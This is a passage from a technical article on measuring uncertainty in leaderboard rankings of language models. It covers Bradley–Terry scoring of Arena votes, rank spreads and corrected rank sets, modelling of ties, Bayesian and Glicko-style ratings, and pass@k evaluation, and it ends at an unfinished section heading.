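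The selection may still have been useful, because a group can be better on average even if nobody can say which of its members are better. Using a method by Andrews and colleagues, Mogstad and colleagues estimated that the selected neighbourhoods exceeded the rest by between 3.4 and 9.1 income percentiles on average. That interval is valid on average over the neighbourhoods that might have been selected. A stricter interval, valid for the particular neighbourhoods chosen, ran from −3.0 to 9.1, so those neighbourhoods could have been worse than the rest on average.

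### A method for small samples

The bootstrap critical values are approximate and become more accurate as the sample grows. Chandra and Xie's guarantee holds at any sample size, provided that the analyst can simulate the chance errors from a known distribution. They assume that the true scores are distinct, though the scores can be arbitrarily close together.

Their method treats each observed score as the true score plus an error. If the analyst knew the five errors in the five-model example, subtracting them from the observed scores would give the true order. The errors are unknown, but the analyst can define a region that contains them with 95% probability. Subtracting every combination of errors in that region gives a set of possible orders, which includes the true order at least 95% of the time.

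For instance, the analyst might choose the region in which no two errors differ by more than 3.86 points. Only eight of the 120 possible orders of the five models then remain. All eight put A first and both B and C ahead of E. They imply the same rank sets as Tukey's test. The method's advantage is that it also works where the normal distribution doesn't apply. Chandra and Xie use it to rank medians and other quantiles of unknown distributions, football teams with unusually variable results, and items from data that record only people's first choices.

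Checking every possible order soon becomes impossible, since 10 models have 3.6 million orders and 20 have about 2.4 × 10^18. Chandra and Xie therefore simulate many errors, record the order each one produces, and discard any order that reverses too many pairs in the observed order. The final confidence set contains only the remaining orders that also pass the original test.

The filter adds two ways to lose the true order. First, the true order may reverse more pairs than the limit allows. Chandra and Xie suggest setting the limit so that this happens 5% or 10% of the time, which reduces a 95% guarantee to 90% or 85%. An analyst who wants 95% overall could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the filter and 2.5% for the original region. In the five-model example, the required gap would rise from 3.86 to about 4.2 points. The 4-point gap between C and E would then be too small, so C's set before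 filtering would widen to second to fifth and E's to third to fifth.

Second, the simulations may never produce the true order. Running enough of them makes this risk negligible, but the number needed can be enormous when models have similar true scores. For ten models with almost equal true scores, only about one simulation in 3.6 million reproduces the true order. The filter therefore saves the most work when the models' scores are far apart, which is also when simpler methods can rank them.

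## Intervals for rankings made from human votes

The tests in the previous section start from a score for each model, but when people vote between pairs of answers, an analyst first has to estimate the scores from the votes. Arena began collecting such votes in April 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes and 427 models for its text leaderboard.

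Ranking by the share of votes won would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating all the scores together.

### The Bradley–Terry model

If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Arena prints its scores on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

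P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

One unit on the first scale equals 400 / ln(10), or 173.7 points. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the conversion "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, since it leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. In November 2026 the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the second by 7 points, which gives it a predicted 51% of the votes between the two.

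Analysts choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and let p be A's chance of winning a vote. The logarithm of the likelihood is

60 × ln(p) + 40 × ln(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.6, which requires a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, or 70 points. With more models, the analyst adds up such terms for every pair and searches for the scores that maximise the total. At the maximum, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

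The model can also compare competitors that never met. If B beats C by 60 votes to 40 as well, A's estimated lead over C is 141 points, which implies a 69% chance of beating C. This only works if a chain of votes connects the two. It also assumes that one score per competitor explains every matchup, which can't be true if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

A new model that has won all its votes has no finite best score, because a higher one always fits better. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique, finite score. When a model has only a few votes, the size of the penalty largely determines its score.

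### Only differences count

Adding 50 points to every score leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so votes can determine only the differences between scores. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero point. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero in their formulas. Another option is to fix the average of all the scores.

The choice affects the error bars but not the ranking. Suppose the analyst fixes the score of a model with only 500 votes. That model's error, about 15.5 points, then passes into every other model's score. This raises the standard error of a model with 20,000 votes from about 2.5 points to 15.7. Two such models need a gap of about 62 points before their 95% intervals stop overlapping, although a direct test would separate them at 7 points, because the shared error moves both scores together and cancels in the difference. Fixing the average instead avoids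 most of this problem in a long table.

### Three ways to calculate the standard error

The first method uses the curvature of the log-likelihood. If the likelihood falls steeply on either side of the best score, the data rule out other values and the standard error is small. For two models and n votes, the curvature is n × p × (1 − p), and

standard error = 1 / √( n × p × (1 − p) )

For A's 60 wins in 100 votes, the standard error is 1 / √24 = 0.204, or 35 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 1 to 140 points, which barely excludes zero.

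With many models, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for each model. Fixing the zero point of the scores and then inverting this matrix gives V, the matrix of the scores' variances and covariances. The standard error of the difference between the scores of models i and j is then √(V_ii + V_jj − 2V_ij).

The factor p × (1 − p) measures how much each vote adds to precision. It is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, so a lopsided pair needs almost three times as many votes for the same precision. Arena therefore concentrated votes on models of similar strength. Chiang and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the pair expected to shorten the intervals most. Compared with this rule, choosing pairs at random took 54% more votes to estimate the win rates with a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores.

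For a model that plays even matches against well-established opponents, the 95% margin is about 681 / √n points, where n is the number of votes. This gives 10.4 points for 4,273 votes and 6.0 for 12,696. Arena publishes margins of 10 and 6 for models with those vote counts.

The second method, the "sandwich" formula, replaces the variation that the model predicts with the variation in the actual votes. For a single gap,

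variance = Σ(y − p)² / [Σ p × (1 − p)]²

where y is 1 if A wins the vote, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie. The two methods agree when the Bradley–Terry model is right and every vote has a winner. They differ when there are ties. Suppose A wins 48 votes, B wins 28 and 24 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win again gives A 60%, so the curvature formula still gives 35 points. The sandwich formula gives 31, because ties vary less than wins and losses do.

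They also differ when some votes count more than others. Suppose B and C have equal, well-established scores, and A wins 60% of 900 votes against B but only 50% of 100 votes against C. No single score for A fits both results. Without weights, A wins 59% overall and leads by 63 points. If A had met C 900 times and B 100 times, the same win rates would put A only 7 points ahead. Chiang and colleagues remove this dependence on how often each pair meets by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was selected. Both opponents then count equally, and A leads by 35 points.

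Equal weighting makes the estimate less precise because the 100 votes against C now carry half the weight. The sandwich standard error is 18.5 points. Treating the weighted votes as 1,000 ordinary ones in the curvature formula would give 11.

The third method is the bootstrap, which resamples the votes and refits all the scores each time. In large samples it should agree with the sandwich formula. Chiang and colleagues compared the two on 213,576 past votes and often could not tell the intervals apart by eye. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples and slightly narrower in large ones, so the team adopted them.

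Arena's public code nevertheless used the bootstrap for some time. Its replacement, Arena-Rank, calculates the intervals with a formula, and LMArena, as the company was then called, reports that it runs over 30 times faster than the old code. The formula explains only part of that speedup. Thorrez, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, had already cut the bootstrap version's running time from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. Arena-Rank also reweights votes so that models with fewer votes are treated fairly.

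Sample output from LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the printed margin of 6.46 points.

All three methods normally treat votes as independent. If one person casts many votes that reflect the same taste, the standard errors will be too small. Resampling people instead of votes would account for this.

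### From approximate ranks to rank spreads

The 2024 paper gave each model an "approximate ranking" of one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. The intervals had to contain all the true scores at once with 95% probability. When they contained all the true scores, no model's approximate rank was worse than its true rank. Several models could share first place, and the ranking did not show how low each model's true rank might be.

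The paper built these intervals from a single confidence region for all the scores, which makes them very long. For 50 models, each interval extends 8.1 standard errors on either side of the score, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. A correction based on the largest of 50 independent errors would give intervals extending only about 3.3 standard errors on either side. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their correction was conservative and also reported the ordinary intervals.

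In November 2025 Arena replaced this system with two numbers. The *raw rank* is the model's place by score, without ties. The *rank spread* runs from the best to the worst rank that the models' intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Arena's formula for the worst rank omits the word "other". Taken literally, it would count the model itself and make every worst rank one place too low in the table.

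Suppose A's interval runs from 10 to 12, B's from 7 to 11 and C's from 5 to 8.

| Model | Interval | Intervals entirely above | Other upper limits above its lower limit | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–12 | none | B | 1–2 |
| B | 7–11 | none | A, C | 1–3 |
| C | 5–8 | A | A, B | 2–3 |

Arena's announcement calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule A and C are tied, since both could be second. But A's interval lies entirely above C's, so no scores within the intervals put C level with A or above it. The spreads overlap only because A is second if B is first and C third, while C is second if A is first and B third. A reader comparing two models should therefore look at their scores rather than their rank spreads.

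The same thing happens on the real leaderboard. An undated version of Arena's text table, with scores close to those of 22 November 2026, begins as follows:

| Raw rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

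The rank spreads of the first and fourth models both include third place, so the two models count as tied. Yet their score intervals don't overlap, since the first model's starts at 1516 and the fourth's ends at 1513.

Rank spreads widen quickly when Arena divides the votes by category. On hard English prompts, Arena's top model has only 1,022 votes and a score of 1544 ± 19, and its rank spread runs from 1 to 13.

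The spread comes from ordinary 95% intervals, one per model, so it has no stated probability of containing the true rank. Like any overlap rule, it is strict for a single pair but makes no correction for the number of models. For example, the gap between the second and third models is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference if their errors are independent. That would be significant for a pair chosen in advance, but the overlap rule narrowly fails to separate them. A test corrected for 426 rivals would also fail to separate them, because it requires a gap of about 3.85 standard errors.

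The votes behind a table can also change. Arena's image leaderboard has included votes from the site's Agent Mode since October 2026 (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). If Agent Mode users make different requests from other voters, the models' true scores on the leaderboard change. In July 2026, Arena also announced rankings that use reward models, which are AI models trained to predict users' preferences (*Product Changelog*, 2026). Intervals calculated from sampling variation in votes would not cover errors in those predictions.

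### A check on 140,000 votes

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that Arena publishes its ranking code but only a fraction of its votes. Outsiders can therefore test the method more easily than they can reproduce the current table. Neuhof and Benjamini used a released set of about 140,000 votes and kept the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. They fitted the scores with code adapted from Arena-Rank, tested the differences between them and applied Holm's correction separately for each model.

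The corrected rank sets matched Arena's rank spreads for 23 of the 45 models, were wider for 21, and were narrower for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first under both methods.

| Model | Raw rank | Score (95% interval) | Rank spread | Holm-corrected rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 1082.7 (1076.2–1089.2) | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 | 977.0 (970.7–983.4) | 27–32 | 25–35 |
| Magistral Medium | 45 | 890.5 (878.5–902.6) | 43–45 | 44–45 |

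The two methods often give similar results because the overlap rule happens to be about as strict as the correction at this table size. With equal and independent errors, intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 2.77 standard errors of the difference. With 44 rivals, Holm's procedure requires a gap of 3.25 at its first step and less at each later step. In a table of 427 models, the first step would require 3.85 while the overlap rule would stay at 2.77, so the overlap rule's rank spreads would more often be too narrow.

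Claude Sonnet 4's set grew the most, from six places to eleven. The overlap rule separates it from five models, three below and two above, that the corrected tests can't separate from it.

Magistral Medium's set shrank because Holm's thresholds fall as the procedure goes on. Magistral Medium's interval overlaps with that of Mistral Small 3.1, which scored 19.6 points higher, so Arena's rule does not determine their order. If the errors are roughly independent, the gap is 2.4 standard errors. By the time Holm's procedure reaches this comparison, it has found 42 models better than Magistral Medium, and the threshold has fallen to 2.24 standard errors.

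The corrected sets have marginal coverage, so the 95% applies to each model separately. They also assume that the Bradley–Terry model and the normal approximation hold. The check therefore supports Arena's spreads as a rough guide for 45 models, but it doesn't guarantee their coverage.

The results also depend on which models are included. Arena-Rank's sample output uses the same votes but includes Grok 4 and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are not among the 45. Both scored above o3, which came fourth instead of second. Their margins were 15 and 16 points, more than twice o3's.

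### Theory for long leaderboards

The usual proof that fitted scores are approximately normal assumes that the number of models stays fixed while the number of votes grows. That assumption is questionable for Arena, where 427 models form 90,951 pairs with an average of about 100 votes per pair. Models that left the site early were also never compared with recent ones.

*Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao and two co-authors, 2021) proves normal approximations that hold even when each competitor has met only a small share of the others, and uses them to build confidence intervals for ranks. It derives these from intervals for individual scores, which tends to make them wider than necessary. Later work tests the differences between scores directly. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai,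 2026) cites several such papers, including one from 2024 by Jianqing Fan, Jikai Hou and Mengxin Yu that lets the number of competitors grow and takes their characteristics into account.

### Modelling ties and similar models

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties, although Arena's voters can declare them. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) extend the model to handle ties, which they call "an integral aspect of human-judged comparisons".

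Counting a tie as half a win for each model moves their scores closer together. If A wins 60% of the decisive votes against B and 24% of all votes are ties, A's lead falls from 70 points to 53. Leaving ties out keeps the lead at 70 points but discards data. Arena publishes a version of its table that excludes tied votes, in which the gap between the first and tenth models is 36 points instead of 29. The top model's margin grows from 10 points to 13, but its rank spread remains 1–3.

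A third option is to predict ties. In a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a voter declares a winner only if one answer seems better by more than some threshold. With a lead of d and a threshold of η,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − η)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + η))

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If equal models tie 20% of the time, for example, the threshold must be about 70 points. With a 100-point lead, A then wins 54% of votes, B wins 27% and the rest are ties.

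This version predicts the same share of ties for all pairs of models with the same gap. But two models that give nearly identical answers probably tie more often than two equally good models with different styles. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold differ between pairs. Estimating a separate threshold for every pair would add tens of thousands of parameters on today's leaderboard, so they build the thresholds from a few parameters per model. They found this fits the votes much better.

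They also add a covariance between models' performances. This is separate from the covariance between errors in the scores, which shrinks as votes accumulate. If two models do well on the same prompts, their covariance is positive and the difference in their performance varies less from prompt to prompt, so a model with a small advantage wins more consistently. If the typical variation in the difference halves, a 100-point lead has the effect of a 200-point lead, and the chance of winning rises from 64% to 76%.

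As with the scores, votes don't fully determine these covariances, because different sets of covariances can imply the same variation in every pairwise difference and therefore the same win rates. Ameli and colleagues add constraints to obtain a stable solution and use the results to group similar models. Readers can interpret the variation in the differences, but not the individual covariances.

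### Different ranks for different prompts

A single score per model averages over everything people ask. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's score depend on the prompt:

score of model i on prompt x = b_i + x₁c_i1 + x₂c_i2 + …

Each x describes a feature of the prompt, for example with a 1 if the prompt involves code and a 0 if not. Each c is the effect of one feature on one model's score. Arena's style-controlled leaderboards also add features to the Bradley–Terry model, but they do so to adjust for the style of the answers.

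For a given kind of prompt, Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimate the difference between each pair of models, then use Mogstad and colleagues' method to build rank sets from these differences.

The method was applied to ten models in the 140,000-vote data, leaving out ties and using ten category tags. The table shows estimated ranks for prompts with exactly one tag, with marginal 95% rank sets in brackets.

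| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Grok 4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Some differences between categories are too large to attribute to chance in a single set. Qwen-Max is among the top four for code but no better than sixth for prompts tagged only with specificity. In mathematics, the top three models have the same rank set, so their order means little.

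The rank sets are wide partly because the method has to estimate 99 free parameters instead of nine for ten models, after fixing the zero points. The full results also contain 100 marginal rank sets, a few of which may well be wrong, so the most striking result in the table deserves some caution.

Single-tag prompts may also be unusual. One of the paper's examples, a request for brand names that combine Lego and résumé building, has three tags. The method assumes that tag effects add up, and uses prompts with several tags to help estimate each effect. If specificity matters more in creative writing than in code, the estimate for specificity alone could be misleading. Rankings for combinations of tags differ just as sharply. Grok 4 ranked last for a mixture representing complex coding tasks, with a rank set containing only tenth place, and first for a creative mixture, with a set containing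 only first place.

A second analysis used about 55,000 votes to rank five older models at different prompt lengths, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Here the rank sets have simultaneous coverage. For prompts of about 14 to 88 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last, while the other two could each be third or fourth. Above 1,127 tokens, every model could hold any rank.

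That doesn't mean the five models are equally good at long prompts. The method assumes that each model's score changes linearly with prompt length, so small errors in the slopes become large errors in the scores far from the typical length. Avelar Menendez and colleagues show that at extreme lengths the ranking depends only on the slopes. The slopes did not differ significantly here, so the rank sets eventually had to include every place. More votes on long prompts would help narrow them.

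## Bayesian models of comparisons and repeated attempts

Under the basic Bradley–Terry model, an AI model that has won every vote has no finite maximum-likelihood score, and one with only five votes can rank almost anywhere in the table. A Bayesian version adds a prior, which keeps both scores from becoming too extreme. Its posterior also gives the probability that an AI model holds each rank, rather than only a range of ranks.

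### A prior for paired comparisons

The simplest prior assumes that the models' scores θ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Let w_ij be the number of votes that model i won against model j, and p_ij the Bradley–Terry chance that i beats j, which depends on θ_i − θ_j. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives

posterior density ∝ ∏ p_ij^(w_ij) × ∏ exp(−θ_i² / 2τ²)

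The first product runs over every ordered pair of models and the second over every model.

Suppose a new model wins all 10 of its votes against model B, which has so many votes that its score of 0 is practically exact. With the prior, the most probable score is the one that satisfies

10 × (1 − p) = θ / τ²

where p is the new model's chance of beating B. The left side shrinks as θ grows, because further wins become less surprising, while the right side grows. With τ = 1, or 174 points on Arena's scale, the two sides are equal at θ = 1.63, or 284 points. A single win would give the model 70 points, and 100 straight wins would give it 584.

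With so few votes, the result depends heavily on τ. Doubling τ raises the model with ten wins from 284 points to 460. An analyst can estimate τ from the rest of the table, as in the two-stage model for test scores, but should also report how much the ranks of new models change under other reasonable values of τ.

### Drawing ranks from the posterior

This posterior has no simple formula, so the analyst samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. One version is the Metropolis algorithm, which dates from 1953:

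1. Start with any set of scores.
2. Choose a model and add a random amount to its score, as likely to be negative as positive.
3. Divide the posterior density at the new scores by the density at the old ones.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new scores. If not, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
5. Record the current scores and go back to step 2.

The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two densities, so the analyst doesn't need the constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. For the model with ten wins, a step from 1.0 to 1.5 multiplies the density by 1.6, so the algorithm always takes it. A step from 1.5 to 2.5 multiplies the density by 0.46, so the algorithm takes it 46% of the time. In the long run, it visits each set of scores in proportion to its posterior probability. Successive draws resemble each other, so the algorithm has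 to run for a long time.

Ranking the models by score in each draw gives the probability of each rank. Suppose the table contains another well-established model, C, 260 points above B. The new model then comes first in 61% of the draws, second in 38% and third in fewer than 1%, so its expected rank is 1.39. Ten wins and no losses against a weaker opponent are not enough to place it above C with confidence.

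### Updating one result at a time

Some rating systems update scores after each result or batch of results instead of refitting them to all the data. Elo's chess system keeps only one number per player. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman published in 1999, adds a *rating deviation*, the standard deviation of the player's estimated rating. The larger the deviation, the more a player's rating changes after a result.

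Let D be a player's deviation, E the player's expected result (between 0 and 1), and q = ln(10)/400, or 0.00576. For one game,

new variance = 1 / (1/D² + q² × g² × E × (1 − E))

change in rating = q × new variance × g × (result − E)

The factor g reduces the weight of a result against an opponent whose rating is uncertain. It equals 1 / √(1 + 3q²D²/π²), where D is the opponent's rating deviation.

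Suppose a new model and an established one both have a rating of 1500, so the expected score E is 0.5 for each, and the new model wins.

| | New model | Established model |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation before | 200 | 30 |
| g | 0.995 | 0.844 |
| Change in rating | +86 | −2 |
| Deviation after | 174 | 29.9 |

The new model gains 86 points, about 40 times as many as the established model loses. The result is equally surprising for both, but the established model's rating already rests on a lot of evidence.

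TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006 for matching players on Xbox Live, also gives each competitor a mean and a variance. It assumes that a competitor's performance in a game equals its skill plus normal noise, and that the better performance wins. After a result, the exact posterior is no longer normal, so TrueSkill replaces it with a normal distribution that has approximately the same mean and variance. In a two-player game, each competitor's mean changes in proportion to its variance, so a new model with a standard deviation of 200 would move about 44 times as far as an established one with a standard deviation of 30. TrueSkill can also handle teams and games with more than two sides.

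Rating systems that process results in order do not use later evidence to correct earlier updates. If a new model beats an opponent that later turns out to be much stronger than its rating suggested, a joint fit of all the results raises the new model's estimated strength to reflect this, whereas a sequential system leaves the original update unchanged.

The order of the results can also affect the ratings. Suppose a model has a deviation of 350, Glicko's usual value for an unrated player, and starts with the same rating as an opponent whose rating is known exactly. If ratings are updated after each game, a win followed by a loss leaves the model 9 points below the opponent, while a loss followed by a win leaves it 9 points above. A joint fit to both games would rate the two equally in either case. Glicko reduces this problem by processing all games in a rating period together.

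Finally, these systems store no covariances between ratings. If two new models have faced only the same opponent, their ratings share the error in that opponent's rating. Someone who has only the two variances cannot account for this and will overstate the uncertainty about which model ranks higher.

A leaderboard that keeps its votes can avoid all three problems by fitting all its votes jointly. Glicko also increases each player's rating deviation between periods because people's skill changes. This makes less sense for an AI model that stays the same, although developers sometimes change a model without changing its name.

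### Ranking several answers at once

A judge may rank five answers instead of choosing between two. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to such data by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. If item i has score α_i,

P(order) = ∏ exp(α_i) / (sum of exp(α) over item i and all items ranked below it)

Suppose A, B and C have exp(α) values of 4, 2 and 1. The chance of the order A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 38%. With two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Removing an item does not change the probabilities for the order of the remaining items, so A ranks above B two-thirds of the time whether or not C is present.

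The *Mallows model* has no scores. It assumes a central order, and other orders become less likely the further they are from it. In its most common form, the distance is the number of pairs in the opposite order:

P(order) ∝ exp(−φ × number of reversed pairs)

If each reversed pair halves the probability, the central order of three items also has a 38% chance. But swapping the first two items is as likely as swapping the last two, which fits badly if one AI model is far ahead and the others are close together. Plackett–Luce allows the gaps to differ. With a prior on the scores or on the central order, an analyst can sample from either ranking model's posterior and count ranks as before.

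### Leaving two items unordered

Both models assume that a complete order exists, even if the data are too noisy to reveal it. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*. They point out that a judge may regard two items as incomparable, which is different from considering them equal.

Their method gives each item several hidden scores instead of one, and ranks one item above another only if it is higher on all of them. Suppose A has hidden scores of 3 and 1, B has 2 and 2, and C has 1 and 0. A and B both rank above C, but neither ranks above the other because each is higher on one score. In the simplest version, a judge who must rank all three is equally likely to answer A, B, C or B, A, C. More realistic versions allow for errors in which the judge occasionally places an item too high. With one hidden score per item, the simplest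 version becomes the Plackett–Luce model.

When the data come from several judges, the hierarchical part of the method gives each judge a separate partial order and pulls these orders towards a shared one, much as shrinkage pulls noisy scores towards an average. An extension groups judges with similar preferences.

Li and colleagues tested the partial-order method on data from 46 listeners, who each made 30 comparisons among twelve sounds. About 80% of the listeners made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The partial-order method had the best predictive fit of the three models compared, with a WAIC of 1,594 (lower is better), against 2,047 for a mixture of Plackett–Luce models and 3,182 for a mixture of Mallows models. In several groups of listeners, many sounds shared the top layer with no order among them, and a few sounds were clearly worse.

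The evidence that people's preferences are only partly ordered is less consistent. In a second study, 111 participants ranked small sets of sweet-potato varieties. The partial-order method again predicted the data better, but the orders it inferred were almost complete. Li and colleagues call the better fit surprising, given how complex their model is.

The method would be hard to use on a large leaderboard built from votes. In simulations with ten items, only 34% of the order relations it inferred were correct when judges compared two items at a time, versus 81% when they ranked all ten. The most accurate versions can also handle only about 20 items, because they must count all the complete orders that fit a partial one. A faster version handles 50 items but is usually less accurate.

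An unordered pair here also differs from a pair of models with overlapping rank sets. Overlapping sets reflect a shortage of data, so more votes might separate the models, whereas more votes would only confirm that two truly incomparable items have no order.

### Repeated attempts at the same questions

A language model usually answers with some randomness, so it may solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers often summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) instead propose ranking models by the posterior distribution of their average success rate.

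They start with a separate uniform prior for each question. If a model solves a question in c of N attempts, the posterior mean m for that question is

m = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

The estimate for the whole test is the average of m over its M questions, and its variance is

σ² = (1 / M²) × Σ m × (1 − m) / (N + 3)

For answers graded in categories, such as wrong, partly right and right, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta distribution. The analyst adds one to the count in each category and gives each category a weight.

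Ranking models by posterior mean always gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy, because the posterior mean equals (1 + N × accuracy) / (N + 2). The method therefore contributes an estimate of uncertainty, which it calculates without simulation. It treats the questions as fixed, so the true score is the model's success rate on those particular questions, not on similar ones.

The uniform prior favors averages near 50%. If the success rate on each of 30 questions is independent and equally likely to take any value, the average has a prior mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only 5 points. A model that solves 27 of 30 questions with one attempt at each therefore gets a posterior mean of 63%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 72%. With 80 attempts per question, the same 90% accuracy gives a posterior mean of 89%. Hariri and colleagues also provide a formula that converts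 σ into a standard deviation for the ordinary average, which is better to publish when there are few attempts.

One test of the method used 11 simulated models with known success rates on 30 questions. Two of the models had true averages of 62.1% and 60.8%. With 80 attempts at each question, or 2,400 answers per model, the method ranked these two correctly 83.7% of the time. Reaching 94.7% took 199 attempts per question. Few real evaluations use that many, so gaps of about one point on a 30-question test will often remain uncertain even when the questions are fixed.

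On real tests, they measured how many attempts it took for the ranking of 11 models to settle into the order given by all 80 attempts. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), ranking by average accuracy took about 44 attempts, and ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70. This comparison favours accuracy, because the final order is based on accuracy, while pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half the questions and never the rest has an accuracy and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves each question 40% of the time has a lower accuracy but a pass@8 of 98%. Someone who can check eight answers and keep the right one should prefer the second model.

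### Shared ranks that chain together

Hariri and colleagues turn the posterior into ranks by sorting the models and comparing each with the next:

z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Two neighbouring models share a rank if z is below 1.645, the value at which the model with the higher mean has a 95% chance of being better. If both standard deviations equal σ, this threshold corresponds to a gap of 2.3σ between the means. Elsewhere the paper advises against declaring a winner when the 95% credible intervals overlap, a stricter rule that requires a gap of 3.9σ. Neither rule corrects for the number of comparisons.

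Comparing only neighbours can give the same rank to models that are clearly different. Suppose four models have posterior means of 60.0%, 58.5%, 57.0% and 55.5%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. Every pair of neighbours has a z of 1.06, so all four share first place. But the first and last models are 4.5 points apart, with a z of 3.2, and the probability that the first is better is above 99.9%. In a long table with small, even gaps between neighbours, every model could share first place.

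Testing every pair avoids this. Even with the same uncorrected threshold, the counting method for rank sets gives the four models ranks of 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–4, so the first and last models' ranges no longer overlap.

The table of shared ranks in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) does not follow the paper's stated rule. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the models in 15th and 16th place have shared ranks of 7 and 8, although their accuracies of 42.6% and 42.5% are far too close to be separated at a z of 1.645. The published ranks look more like each model was compared with the first member of its group. That method would prevent long chains, but it could still separate two models with nearly identical accuracies if they fell on either side of a cutoff.

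### Seventy-two ways to rank the same answers

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* also compares 72 ranking methods on the same data, which covers 20 models, four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, and 80 attempts per problem. The methods include average accuracy, pass@k, Bradley–Terry, Glicko, TrueSkill, Plackett–Luce, voting rules, and models that estimate each problem's difficulty. Methods that compare models in pairs treat each attempt at a problem as a match, which a model wins if it is right and its opponent is wrong.

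The reference order ranks models by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. With all the data, the other methods reversed an average of 4 to 6 of the 190 model pairs, depending on the competition. Between 19 and 34 methods matched the reference exactly. The worst methods, mostly unusual voting rules and methods that weight problems by difficulty, reversed 20 to 30 pairs.

Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic. Every model made the same number of attempts at the same problems, so a method that counts ties as half a win gives each model a total determined by the accuracies. The choice of method matters more on a leaderboard of votes, where models face different opponents. Even in these four competitions, though, the treatment of ties made a difference. Glicko with ties as draws matched the reference on three of them, while TrueSkill matched it on one.

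Methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with eight questions and three models:

| Questions | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |

Of eight questions, model X solves six, Y five and Z two. In a Bradley–Terry analysis that ignores ties, X beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 6 to 2, while Y beats Z by 3 to 0. X ranks first by questions solved, but Y's perfect record against Z raises its Bradley–Terry score to about 5 points above X's on Arena's scale. Repeating the eight questions a million times would change neither ranking. An interval from either method describes the uncertainty about that method's ranking, so an analyst must first decide which quantity the table should measure.

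With only one attempt per problem, the best methods still reversed 13 to 21 pairs. A method can give stable results without being close to the reference. On the four competitions combined, a version of Nanson's voting rule came closest to its own final order but was further from the accuracy order than plain accuracy was.

### When a prior helps

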